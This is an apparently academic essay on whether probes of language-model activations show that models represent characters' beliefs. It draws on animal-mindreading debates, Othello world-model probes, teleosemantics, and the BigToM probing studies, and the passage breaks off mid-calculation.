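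In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With the new labels, a weighted-sum probe in the later layers classified about 99.5% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found nearly the same gap.

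Simple arithmetic explains it. For an occupied square, let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

c = m × t

A network that stores *m* and *t* along separate directions contains everything needed to work out the color, but doing so requires multiplying the two numbers, which a weighted sum cannot do. A more powerful probe reached about 98% on black and white because it can multiply them.

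Nanda and colleagues then steered the network by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a chosen square. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions averaged 0.10 errors with steering and 2.72 without it. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white seem like natural categories to a person looking at a board, but whose disc it is is more useful for predicting each player's moves in turn.

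The Othello case supports the skeptic up to a point. An unsuitable label scored moderately well, far above the 62% that came from guessing each square's most common state, and it led to a wrong conclusion about how the network stores the board. But the labels "black" and "mine" differ whenever white is about to move, so researchers could choose between them with better experiments, whereas "Joe missed the move" and "Joe had no clear line of gaze to the move" are either both true or both false in every story about Joe. The recipe also applies to Othello, because the list of moves fully determines the board. A skeptic who says that the network represents only cues about Joe should therefore also say that the Othello network represents only combinations of moves, not the board.

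### Truth, belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede cite the Othello result in a broader attack on a common way of looking for beliefs in language models. Researchers check an internal state against a list of features that beliefs should have, and call it a belief if it passes. In one version, the state should generally be accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects and help produce the output. These researchers are looking for the model's own beliefs, but Friedman and Duede's objections apply equally to a search for the beliefs that a model attributes to Joe.

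One objection is that a probe for truth may have picked up another label that fits the same data, such as expert opinion or reasonableness. Something like this happened with an early truth probe. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later researchers used more varied sentences and found directions that generalized better. One group found two directions, one for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Testing sentences on which the two labels disagreed was enough to expose the wrong label, so the objection is a reason for better datasets. It is much harder to answer when the rival label comes from Lurz's recipe, because the skeptic can revise that label to match any new case.

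Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "accepting" something to mean treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial. Like beliefs, acceptances affect what people do and have to fit together to some extent, so an internal state could pass most of the checks and be either one. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs should follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances can change with what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones doesn't test for this difference, and Friedman and Duede think that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project.

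The same ambiguity could arise in the story of Joe. Suppose Joe suspects that the keeper has moved the fruit, but Joe has orders to search the first bag. He acts as if the fruit is there without believing it. In ordinary stories people act on what they believe, so we couldn't tell from a probe trained on such stories whether a direction represents Joe's belief or the assumption he is acting on.

Friedman and Duede propose starting with behavior across many contexts, an approach they call "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis". A language model's environment consists mostly of conversation, so researchers should vary the prompt, the earlier conversation, the tools available to the model, and its training or standing instructions. They should also prefer severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Friedman and Duede follow an argument in neuroscience by Krakauer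 and colleagues about weakly electric fish. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, the researchers learned that such signals come mostly from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produce narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

In one of Friedman and Duede's examples, Geng and colleagues asked language models for their opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and had them make a related choice, such as which utensils to use. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Geng and colleagues could observe this without deciding whether the models had beliefs.

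This is a sensible way to find out when to trust a model, which is Friedman and Duede's main concern, but on its own it can't separate mindreading from behavior-reading. Comparative psychologists varied contexts for decades, and each new context gave critics new cues that could explain the behavior. Researchers can, however, vary the context and record activations together. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability can produce important results, and deny only that it provides most of the explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the contrast between behavior and mechanism is misleading, because odd failures and edge cases suggest which mechanism to look for. With Joe's orders, for instance, researchers could write stories in which his beliefs and his instructions conflict, and see which of the two the variable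 follows.

### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) raise a more sweeping objection in *Going Whole Hog*. They claim that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a system has a mental state. They argue that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs and desires, based on what the models do in conversation.

To show that it is not necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. When she talks, she doesn't use the module but relies on shortcuts, such as remembering a sentence and swapping a few words. At quieter times, the module checks what the shortcuts produce and corrects them. Cappelen and Dever hold that she is following the rules of grammar, although someone who recorded her brain while she talked would find only the shortcuts. The module could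 even be outside her head, in the form of a linguist who corrects her or a community with shared habits of speech.

A language model may be in a similar position, since people who understand minds wrote most of the text it learned from. It may have learned only shortcuts about doors and blindfolds, and Cappelen and Dever's reasoning would still allow us to say that it reasons about what Joe believes. That would be a different definition of mindreading from Penn and Povinelli's, which requires an *ms* variable. Under their definition, a thorough search that found only separate shortcuts would count against mindreading.

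Their argument about sufficiency is more serious. Suppose researchers studying a network that identifies animals in pictures work out which image most excites a certain unit, and say that the image shows a dog's snout. They conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by detecting snouts. Cappelen and Dever reply that the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and that the researchers supplied the words "dog's snout". Something about the network would have to make the unit's activity *about* snouts, and interpretability tools do not reveal what that is. They compare the researchers' conclusion to finding that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle, and inferring that the person is thinking about Argentina.

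Finding the image that most strongly activates a unit is weak evidence. Researchers who also changed the unit's activity would learn much more about what it does in the network, but they would still have to argue from what the unit does to what it is about. Cappelen and Dever say that probe results might support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical reasoning.

### Presence, use and content

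"Does the network represent what Joe knows?" combines three questions. Does a single variable group the different ways of missing the move? Does the network use that variable to produce its answers? What is the variable about? Williams and colleagues similarly recommend separating a representation's vehicle, the internal component that does the representing, from its content, which is what the component represents.

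Lurz's recipe does not affect the question of whether a shared variable is present. A skeptic can describe a network with 24 separate links and one with a shared variable equally well in terms of cues, but researchers can still tell the two networks apart by disabling their parts. If a network has the shared variable, every behavior-reading hypothesis that posits only separate rules is false of it.

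This holds only if researchers limit how they look for the variable. They often test a proposed algorithm by mapping its variables onto a network's activations. If the map is good, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They obtained perfect scores even with language models whose weights were random. With maps that powerful, researchers could find both a mindreading algorithm and a behavior-reading one in the same network. Linear maps avoid this problem, but some networks seem to store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They also found that the map needed for a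 perfect match became simpler during training, which suggests that training organizes a network in ways that simple tools can detect.

Inspection can also test whether a network uses a variable. The skeptic's rival hypothesis already grants that the variable drives the answers, so no intervention will refute it, but an intervention can show that a variable is idle. A variable can also be one of several routes to an answer. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of an Othello game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that it uses shortcuts when few squares are left. Yet changing the stored board still changed the moves it predicted. A network could similarly have both a variable for what Joe knows and a shortcut from "door shut" to "first bag".

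The recipe still leaves open a variable's content, or what the variable is about. Joe's belief and the list of cues are two answers for the same variable, and the objections about rival labels and the dog's snout also concern content. Interventions have the same problem. Williams and colleagues report Jacqueline Harding's argument that one method of erasing information from activations fails to distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one. If "saw the move" and "had a clear line of gaze" lie along the same direction, erasing one also erases the other.

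### What the cues have in common

The skeptic can be challenged even about content, because a long list of cues is a poor explanation if the items have nothing in common except the mental state they indicate. Buckner illustrates the point with cows. People recognize cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, and a horse in a good enough costume could fool anyone. Yet few would conclude that people think only about a combination of looks, moos and smells, and never about cows. This is an example of the distal content problem, which is the problem of explaining why a state is about a distant thing rather than the nearer evidence that triggers it. Buckner suggests that the cues may belong together because they indicate the same thing.

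The six cues in Joe's story are not a good test of this reply, because they also share the lack of a clear line of gaze. A better test would use stories that separate gaze from knowledge. Joe's door might be shut, but Mary tells him about the move or he overhears the keeper mention the second bag. Or he might watch the move but mistake the fruit for a stone, or forget what he saw by the following week. If the variable gets all of these right, the skeptic needs a list such as "a clear line of gaze, or a report from Mary, or an overheard remark, except in poor light or after a week". "What Joe knows" explains why these items belong together and helps predict what else belongs on the list, whereas the items have nothing observable in common from which to predict the next one.

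The skeptic can answer that the items share a consequence, since people go to the bag where the fruit really is after any of them. Buckner's imagined chimpanzee groups situations this way, by the behavior that follows. But what follows depends on what Joe wants. If he is hungry, he goes to the second bag. If he wants to keep the fruit from Mary, he may stay away from the second bag and point her to the first. If he dislikes fruit, he may do nothing. The consequences therefore vary as much as the cues do, and knowing where the fruit is accounts for both.

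A long enough list could still reproduce every one of these cases, since *g*(*x*) does, but it would not explain why training grouped these stories together and left others out. The hypothesis about knowledge offers a reason, because people write stories in which characters act on what they know, and a variable that tracks this helps to predict the text. The strength of this reply for a given network depends on whether the network's variable also responds correctly to cues that were not used to find it. If the variable responds only to doors, curtains and blindfolds, "no clear line of gaze" is a better name for it.

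## The case that the dispute is about what counts as representing

Two researchers could agree on every measurement of the network and still name the variable differently. One would say it represents what Joe knows, and the other that it represents the signs of what Joe knows. On a third view, this disagreement is about what counts as representing a mental state and what counts as evidence for it, so better experiments of the usual kind will not end it. Halina and Buckner both defend versions of this view. Halina thinks the two sides already share a workable definition of mindreading, Penn and Povinelli's, but that the critics ask for evidence no mindreader could supply. Buckner thinks the two sides have never agreed on what it takes for a state to be about something. Both wrote about animals, so applying their arguments to networks is an extrapolation.

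### The mindreader's dilemma

Halina traces the critics' reasoning back to the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, who objected to explaining behavior by inner states. If going without water reliably makes a rat thirsty, and thirst reliably makes it drink, then a psychologist can link the lack of water directly to the drinking and leave out the thirst. In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel generalized this into a puzzle called the theoretician's dilemma. Scientists use theoretical terms such as "gene" to connect some observations with others. They could do without a term that fails to connect them, and also without one that succeeds, because a law linking the observations directly could replace it.

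The critics of animal mindreading credit chimpanzees with memories and abstract rules, so they are not behaviorists about them. But in Halina's view, they put the chimpanzee in the position of Hempel's scientist. The chimpanzee observes doors and barriers, and uses the idea of seeing to connect them with what the dominant chimpanzee does next. If that idea works, a rule linking barriers directly to behavior would work too. Halina calls this the mindreader's dilemma. It applies to every mindreader, including an adult human, because no one can observe another's mental states directly.

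Hempel thought scientists should ask what a theory contributes to their goals, and Halina gives the same answer about mindreading. He did not conclude that scientists should give up theoretical terms. The dilemma is also a problem for critics who believe that the ability to theorize about hidden causes is what makes human minds special. Clatterbuck (2018) points out in *The Logical Problem and the Theoretician's Dilemma* that if the dilemma shows that animals have no use for theories, it also casts doubt on the claim that theories do anything special for humans. She argues that two historical replies to Hempel suggest ways to test whether animals can theorize.

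### Evidence from many experiments

Several experiments together may provide evidence even if no single one can exclude the rival explanation. Halina describes how comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, work in terms of two methods from John Stuart Mill. In the method of difference, they change one factor, keep the rest constant and see whether the outcome changes. For example, they might change whether the dominant animal can see the food, then observe what the subordinate does. But they cannot change what the dominant animal sees without also moving a barrier or turning the animal's head.

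They therefore add the method of agreement, which keeps the factor of interest constant and varies everything else. The dominant may fail to see the food because it is facing away, its eyes are closed or something blocks its view. If these cases share only the fact that the dominant cannot see the food, and subordinates treat them all alike, then the subordinates' internal variable tracks what the dominant sees.

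Psychologists have also used these standards to argue against mindreading. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees were mostly indifferent to whether a person could see them, and that when they seemed to care, they were following a particular cue. Most of the field accepted that chimpanzees did not understand seeing, until the food competitions and other experiments gave positive results. Povinelli and Eddy had made chimpanzees choose which of two people to beg from, an unfamiliar situation that took hundreds of trials to learn. In 2004 Kaminski and colleagues tested chimpanzees with one person at a time and found them more sensitive to whether that person could see.

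Both methods also work on a network. Comparing two versions of Joe's story that differ only in whether his door is open applies the method of difference, and comparing the six ways of missing the move applies the method of agreement. But the methods have the same weakness here. Halina concedes that an observable cue common to all the experiments would undermine the case for mindreading. She thinks psychologists have ruled out such a cue, while Lurz thinks a clear line of gaze is one.

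Halina also argues, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, that the rival explanation lacks support, because data support a hypothesis only if the test would probably have shown it to be false if it were. She gives the example of weighing a runner before and after a marathon on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. If the scale reads 50 kilograms both times, that is good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms. It is no evidence that she did not lose half a kilogram, because the scale would have given the same reading if she had.

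Halina argues that, by this standard, the experiments support mindreading and not behavior-reading. The mindreading hypothesis implied in advance that chimpanzees would prefer to steal through an opaque tunnel, and it would have lost support if they had not. She compares critics to a man who shoots at a board and then draws a target around the holes, because they counted the failures in such experiments as evidence for behavior-reading and explained each success with a new rule.

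Lurz replied to Halina that this is unfair to particular behavior-reading hypotheses. The line-of-gaze hypothesis implied that subordinates would go for the food behind the barrier. If they had gone for the food in the open, it would have failed along with the mindreading hypothesis. He also listed several rules that experiments had refuted, including the one about intimidation. In another reply, Kristin Andrews noted that the mindreading hypothesis can also be kept after failed experiments, because researchers can blame an unmotivated animal or an unnatural task, as in the reinterpretation of Povinelli and Eddy's results. Halina answered that she was not convinced anyone would have derived the line-of-gaze predictions without already knowing the results.

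Her argument is strong against the unlimited list of cues, which predicts nothing because a skeptic can extend it after every experiment. It is much weaker against the hypothesis that the network's variable tracks lines of gaze. If that hypothesis is right, the variable will not change when Mary tells Joe about the move, and researchers can test whether it does. In the same discussion, Halina called research on the underlying neural mechanisms one of the most promising ways forward.

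Even a variable that passed every such check might not satisfy everyone. In *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, a set of lecture slides, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill accepts Halina's claim that the problem is a skeptical one but rejects her conclusion. He asks why an animal couldn't track mental states in a wide variety of circumstances without representing them. The answer depends on what representing requires beyond reliable tracking, which Buckner thinks is the real point of disagreement.

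### Yellow bananas behind red barriers

Buckner suggests that the logical problem should have been called the semantic problem, because he regards it as a case of the distal content problem. Anyone who derives content from causes and correlations has to solve that problem. If a concept were about whatever it varies with most closely, nobody could think about cows, only about their looks, moos and smells. Critics who say that chimpanzees represent only lines of gaze therefore need to explain why people are not limited in the same way. Otherwise, their doubts apply to all representation, not just to that of chimpanzees.

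His main evidence that cleverer experiments will not help is Lurz's fake-banana experiment. Lurz designed it so that the subordinate could not learn in advance how the dominant reacts to bananas behind transparent barriers. The two animals first compete for real and fake bananas without such barriers. The subordinate then learns alone how a red barrier and a clear one affect the way colors look, using toys and similar objects but never bananas. In the test, the experimenters put a yellow banana behind the red barrier and an orange one behind the clear barrier.

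Buckner's behavior-reader would still take the yellow banana, as a mindreader would, because it groups yellow objects behind a red barrier with orange objects in the open. He illustrates this kind of grouping with a Japanese colleague who was learning to drive in Germany. At night in Japan, a flashing red light at a crossing means stop, and a flashing yellow light means the driver has the right of way. In Germany, the colleague saw a driver slow down at a flashing yellow light with no other traffic around, and concluded that flashing yellow in Germany meant the same as flashing red in Japan. He could then predict that cross traffic would not yield to a driver facing a flashing yellow light, without needing to consider what any driver saw or believed.

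The subordinate might learn its equivalence by noticing that it first reached for yellow toys behind the red barrier as if they were orange. Experimenters could prevent this by letting it watch objects slide behind the barriers without ever touching them. But objects also appear to offer opportunities for action, which psychologists call affordances. A pencil in a glass of water looks bent, so it seems graspable where it is not. Likewise, a yellow toy behind a red barrier seems to offer whatever an orange toy offers. An animal could group the two situations by these apparent affordances without any idea of how things look to others. Buckner thinks no further control can exclude this, because an animal that learns how a barrier changes appearances also learns how it changes apparent affordances.

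The grouping is quite sophisticated and might be enough to count as mindreading by Penn and Povinelli's weaker standard. Researchers could agree on exactly what the chimpanzee had learned and still disagree about whether to call it mindreading.

For a language model, the distal content problem applies to lines of gaze as well as to knowledge, because the model receives only words, whereas a chimpanzee can see eyes and barriers. "Joe had no clear line of gaze" goes beyond the words "Joe was wearing a blindfold", just as "Joe did not know" does. So a skeptic who says that the network represents lines of gaze has already accepted that its states can be about more than their immediate evidence, and needs a reason to allow lines of gaze but not knowledge. A more consistent skeptic would say that the network represents only patterns of words. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question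 whether language models represent real things and their causes, or only grammar and which words tend to occur together.

### What a state is for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and the state's history determines that function. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee's sensitivity to lines of gaze may be about seeing, since lines of gaze matter to a chimpanzee only because others act on what they see. In Buckner's thought experiment, other chimpanzees are blind and "see" with their hands, so the direction of their eyes never becomes a guide to which food is safe to take. Philosophers disagree about which part of the history matters. For David Papineau, it is the benefits for survival and reproduction.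 For Ruth Millikan, it is what the systems that use the state need from it. For Fred Dretske, in a 1988 book, it is how learning gave the state control over behavior.

These theories do not always support the more generous interpretation. Chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts partly by weight, and Povinelli suggested that they represent only the effort of lifting a stone. Buckner admits that his argument about seeing does not transfer easily to this case. Animals want to avoid effort for its own sake, so a chimpanzee has a reason to keep track of effort even if it is not a sign of anything else.

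Nick Chater and Heyes had objected that such theories are hard to test because nobody can rerun evolution under different circumstances. Researchers can come much closer to doing so with a network. They can keep the training text, save copies of the network at different stages, and train a second network on altered text, such as stories in which people learn where things are by touch and never by sight. If a similar variable appears in the second network but responds to hands instead of eyes, that would suggest the first network came to use lines of gaze as evidence of knowledge. Such experiments would be expensive with the largest models but practical with small ones.

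What training selects for is less clear. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word, and for each word it incurs a penalty of

−log *p*

where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a story continues "Joe walked to the first bag". A network that cannot tell which bag Joe will choose gives "first" a probability of 0.5 and, with natural logarithms, incurs a penalty of 0.69. A network that keeps track of what Joe knows might give it 0.95 and incur a penalty of 0.05. Now suppose that only one in five such stories uses a shut door to keep Joe ignorant. A network with a rule for doors and nothing else has an average penalty of

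0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 0.56

so it can still improve a great deal by learning about curtains, blindfolds and overheard remarks. These cues all help because they indicate what Joe knows. That is the teleosemantic argument for saying that a variable which combines them is about Joe's knowledge.

However, the penalty depends only on words. A network that misjudges Joe is not penalized as long as it predicts the right word, whereas a subordinate chimpanzee that misjudges what the dominant has seen may be beaten. Like effort for the chimpanzee with the stone, text matters here in its own right and not only as evidence of something else. And if Joe is fictional, the only mental state the variable could track is the one his author gave him. Training may therefore have selected the variable for tracking how people write about minds.

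The difference would show up where people write about minds inaccurately. Suppose characters in fiction notice whispers that real people would miss. If the network predicts that a real witness in a court transcript also heard such a whisper, its variable probably tracks a convention of storytelling. If its predictions adjust to what people can really hear, the variable is better described as tracking what people know. Later stages of training complicate this, because developers often reward a model for answers that people approve of, and their approval depends on what they know and believe.

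### Learning new signs of the same thing

A history of selection can explain why an animal relies on its present cues. In a paper from 1986, Dretske also considered how a system would change its cues as it learned. Buckner adapts this idea. A state can be about seeing, even if it now responds only to eyes and barriers, provided the animal tends to add and drop cues in ways that make the state a better guide to seeing. He sets four conditions:

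- Integration: once the animal has learned a new cue, it can combine it with others and use it in some new situations.
- Flexibility: it can learn some new cues, and it learns them because they indicate the mental state.
- Fallibility: it need not be able to learn every cue, and it may continue to make mistakes.
- Graduality: no sharp line has to separate states that represent seeing from states that do not.

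The animal must also be able to detect some of its errors and change its cues to avoid them.

Buckner argues that humans would fail conditions much stricter than the last two on the list. In an experiment by David Landy and Robert Goldstone, the spacing between symbols affected whether undergraduates judged equations to be valid, even among those who did well on algebra tests. We don't conclude from this that the students lack the concept of a valid equation.

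Buckner proposes testing for integration with an enclosure in which the subordinate sees the barriers from one position and the food from another, and never sees the dominant's eyes. The subordinate would have to combine the two views to work out which food is safe. A skeptic could still say that the animal is learning to track lines of gaze more accurately, rather than learning to track seeing. Buckner replies that a subordinate wants to avoid a beating, and that what the dominant sees leads to beatings. An animal that keeps looking for better predictors of beatings should therefore end up tracking what the dominant sees.

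A network in use cannot learn in Dretske's sense, because its weights are frozen. One substitute is to teach it a new cue within the prompt, which affects its activations but not its weights. Several short episodes could show that the keeper rings a bell whenever he moves the fruit, and that people who hear the bell walk to the second bag. Joe then hears the bell from behind his shut door. If the network has connected the bell with what Joe knows, the variable should change, and so should the answers about where he will point and what will surprise him. If only the answer about where he will walk changes, the network has probably copied the pattern in the episodes.

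The other substitute is to train the network further on stories about the bell, using only the question about walking, and then ask it the remaining questions. This is closer to Dretske's idea of learning, but it changes the system under study. A network that links the bell to the shared variable after more training may not have been disposed to do so before. It is also unclear whether the network detects its own errors, since an external training procedure compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts its weights.

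A subject can also respond correctly to a new cue without mindreading. Heyes imagines a chimpanzee that hesitates to approach food after seeing a rival watch someone hide it. The chimpanzee then hesitates when the rival merely watches someone glance at the hiding place, although he has never lost food in that situation. He may have inferred that the rival knows where the food is. But glancing may also look similar enough to hiding, or he may have seen the two together so often that one reminds him of the other. Such learned associations are a serious concern with language models, even for unusual cues, because the models are trained on so many stories.

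### "Let's call this 'lobster'"

Critics may feel that teleosemantics only applies the word "mindreading" to something else, like the waiter in a joke Buckner retells, who serves a roach to a diner who ordered lobster and suggests calling it "lobster". On some versions of the theory, a state that responded only to lines of gaze and could never learn another cue would still be about seeing, as long as it was useful because it tracked seeing.

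The result is worse for networks. In the network with 24 separate links, each link might exist because shut doors and blindfolds indicate what Joe knows. On the lenient versions of teleosemantics, each one could then represent his knowledge, and the network used as the clearest example of behavior-reading would count as a mindreader.

Buckner's own conditions avoid this. If researchers trained the network with 24 links to use the bell in answering one question, its other three answers would not improve, so it would fail the integration test. A network with a shared variable could pass. His criterion is therefore strict enough to separate the two kinds of network.

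Heyes makes a related complaint about chimpanzee research. Some researchers credit an animal with understanding "seeing" if it grasps what another animal "registers" and not merely which way it is facing. She argues that unless they say how registering differs from facing, almost any animal that notices how others are oriented could count as a mindreader. She prefers the "minimal theory of mind" that Butterfill and Ian Apperly proposed, because it specifies a modest ability. On their account, an agent registers an object at the place where the agent last encountered it, and will act as if the object is still there. Tracking what Joe registers is enough to predict that he will walk to the first bag. Butterfill and Apperly count this tracking as a variety of mindreading, though the animal does not represent mental states as such. They compare it to avoiding food that smells rotten, which protects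 an animal from toxins it knows nothing about.

This gives researchers something to test for that lies between following cues and fully understanding belief. People can believe in an object that has never existed, but they cannot register one. Suppose Mary tells Joe that there is a melon in a third bag, but the melon never existed. A network that tracks beliefs has a basis for predicting that Joe will look in the third bag, which a network that tracks only registrations lacks.

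Some critics would also require the variable to present Joe's knowledge as something mental. Andrews doubts that this demand is reasonable, because it treats knowledge of behavior and knowledge of minds as separate things. According to functionalists, a mental state just is whatever has certain causes and effects. If a variable responds to the many ways of finding out where the fruit is, and correctly predicts what people do as a result, a functionalist will find it hard to say what understanding is missing. Someone who rejects functionalism can still ask for more, but should explain what difference it would make in the network.

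Buckner also suggests that researchers could avoid choosing among these standards by dropping the word "represent" and describing social skills with more precise models. This is easier with a network than with a chimpanzee, because researchers can list which changes to a story affect the variable and which answers then change. But the list covers only the stories they have tried. To predict how the network will respond to a new story, they still need a hypothesis about what the variable tracks.

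## What it shows when a probe can read off another agent's belief

Several groups have used probes to look for a variable of this kind in language models, and the probes can often recover what a story's characters believe. What this shows depends on which cases the probe had to distinguish, and therefore on how the researchers wrote and labeled their stories.

### Noor and the oat milk

Later studies build on *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). Its stories come from BigToM, a collection that other researchers made by having GPT-4 fill in templates. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In the last sentence, Noor either sees the swap or does not.

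Zhu and colleagues added a statement after the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and gave each story-statement pair two labels. The protagonist label is "true" if Noor would believe the statement, and the oracle label is "true" if the statement is correct in the story.

They fed these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, without asking it a question, and recorded the activations of its attention heads at the end of each text. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They used one probe per label for each of the model's 1,024 heads, which are spread over 32 layers.

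The probes were logistic regressions. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of the head's activations **a**, as described earlier, and turns it into a probability that the label is "true":

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**w** · **a** + *c*)</sup>)

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *c* to reduce −log of the probability given to the right answer, the same kind of penalty used to train language models to predict words. When a probe gives a text 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if the label is "true" and 2.13 if it is "false", so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

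Heads in many layers did very well on the oracle label. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 random training and test splits, the best head averaged 97.8% accuracy. Most heads did no better than guessing on the protagonist label, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% in the main experiment. Over the 100 random splits, the best of these averaged 78.3%, and the ten best were all in the same layer.

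Mistral did much worse when Zhu and colleagues asked it directly what the characters believed. It was right 95% of the time when the character had noticed the event, but only 33% of the time when the character had missed it. In those cases, it usually answered as if the character knew what had really happened. So some heads carried information about the character's belief that the model mostly didn't use in its answers.

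### The labels as a truth table

There are two endings and two statements, so the story of Noor comes in four combinations.

| Does Noor see the swap? | The pitcher contains… | Does this describe the new state? | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | oat milk | No | False | False |
| No | almond milk | Yes | True | False |
| No | oat milk | No | False | True |

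The oracle label depends only on the statement. The protagonist label is true when "Noor sees the swap" and "the statement describes the new state" are both true or both false. Let *s* be +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't, and let *n* be +1 if the statement describes the new state and −1 if it describes the old one. Counting "true" as +1 and "false" as −1,

oracle label = n

protagonist label = s × n

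Zhu and colleagues don't describe their labels this way, but this description follows from the stories they published. As with the color of a disc in Othello, recovering the protagonist label takes multiplication, which a weighted sum can't do. If a head carried only *s* and *n*, along separate directions, this kind of probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. It would then always be right for one of the two endings and right only half the time for the other.

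Averaged over the 100 random divisions, Mistral's best head scored 80.7% on stories in which the character noticed the event and 76.2% on stories in which the character missed it. The published confidence intervals imply that scores on single divisions typically differed from these averages by six or seven percentage points, whereas those of a head that switched between 100% and 50% would have differed by about 25. This suggests that the model itself had combined the cue with the statement, at least roughly, before the probe was applied, which a probe for "Noor sees the swap" could not have shown.

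However, the combination may not represent a belief. BigToM stories state whether the character noticed the event, and in the false-belief stories that Zhu and colleagues print, that sentence contains the word "not". Ravi does not see a monkey eating his mangoes, Cheng does not notice a power cut, and Fatima does not feel the heat from her kiln. A model could therefore produce the protagonist label by checking whether the statement matches the latest state of affairs, then reversing the result if the last sentence about the character contains "not". This doesn't require the model to represent a line of gaze, let alone a belief.

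Zhu and colleagues also measured which words in a story most affected the directions their probes had found. The most influential words were about what the character wanted and did at first, the event that changed things, and whether the character perceived it. We would expect this of a mindreader, but a model that followed the rule about "not" would also depend on the last two.

### Combinations that a model may not need

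There is some evidence that models multiply two signals together even without a use for the result. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which probes recovered the "exclusive or" (XOR) of pairs of features from Llama-2-13B, even though the model had no apparent use for it. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. The protagonist label is the opposite of an XOR, so a probe that can find one can find the other by reversing its weights.

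The participants disagreed about how general this is. One tried something similar on another model, combining the name at the start of a product review with whether the review was favorable. Probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the combination, which is the most a weighted sum of the two features alone could achieve. Another participant argued that accidental combinations should be represented more weakly than features the model uses. They added that combinations with "not" may be a special case, because "not" reverses the truth of a sentence and tracking that is useful for a model.

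A score of 78% on the protagonist label has at least three possible explanations. The model may represent what Noor believes, it may apply a general method for handling "not", or the combination may be a by-product of other computations.

A second collection of stories, ToMi, counts somewhat against the explanation based on "not". In one ToMi story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, with no mention of whether Evelyn noticed. Zhu and colleagues used these stories to train new probes on another model, DeepSeek-7B, and again found that most heads tracked reality and a few in the middle layers tracked the protagonist's belief. In Mistral, the heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86.

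That correlation comes from a different kind of probe, which predicts both labels at once and so chooses among four combinations. The best head averaged 79.0% on this task in BigToM, where guessing would give 25%. This sounds more demanding than predicting one label, but the truth table shows that it is easier in one respect. Each of the four rows has its own pair of labels, so a probe only has to identify the row. It can do that with four weighted sums:

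s + n, s − n, −s + n, −s − n

Whichever is largest gives the row. The probe never has to multiply anything, so it could succeed even if the model kept the cue and the statement entirely separate. Zhu and colleagues took their most effective steering direction from this probe's row for cases where the character is wrong and the statement matches the character's belief. In Noor's story, that direction could be a mixture of "does not see the swap" and "oat milk".

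### Shuffled labels and random words

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended the work to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They used the same BigToM task but probed the residual stream, the running total that each component adds its output to as it passes from layer to layer.

Probes for the oracle label came close to 100% accuracy, and reached 95% even for the smallest model. Probes for the protagonist label reached about 80% for Llama-2-13B and about 60% for Pythia-12B. Further training to follow instructions or hold conversations raised accuracy in the smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference to the largest Llama model. Accuracy also rose with model size. Bortoletto and colleagues fitted curves to this trend, though each Llama-2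 curve rests on only three models.

The gap between the two labels does not have to mean that models are especially bad at representing other minds. Suppose a model's activations show correctly whether Noor saw the swap 85% of the time and whether the statement describes the new state 97% of the time, with independent errors. The product of the two is correct when both are right or both are wrong:

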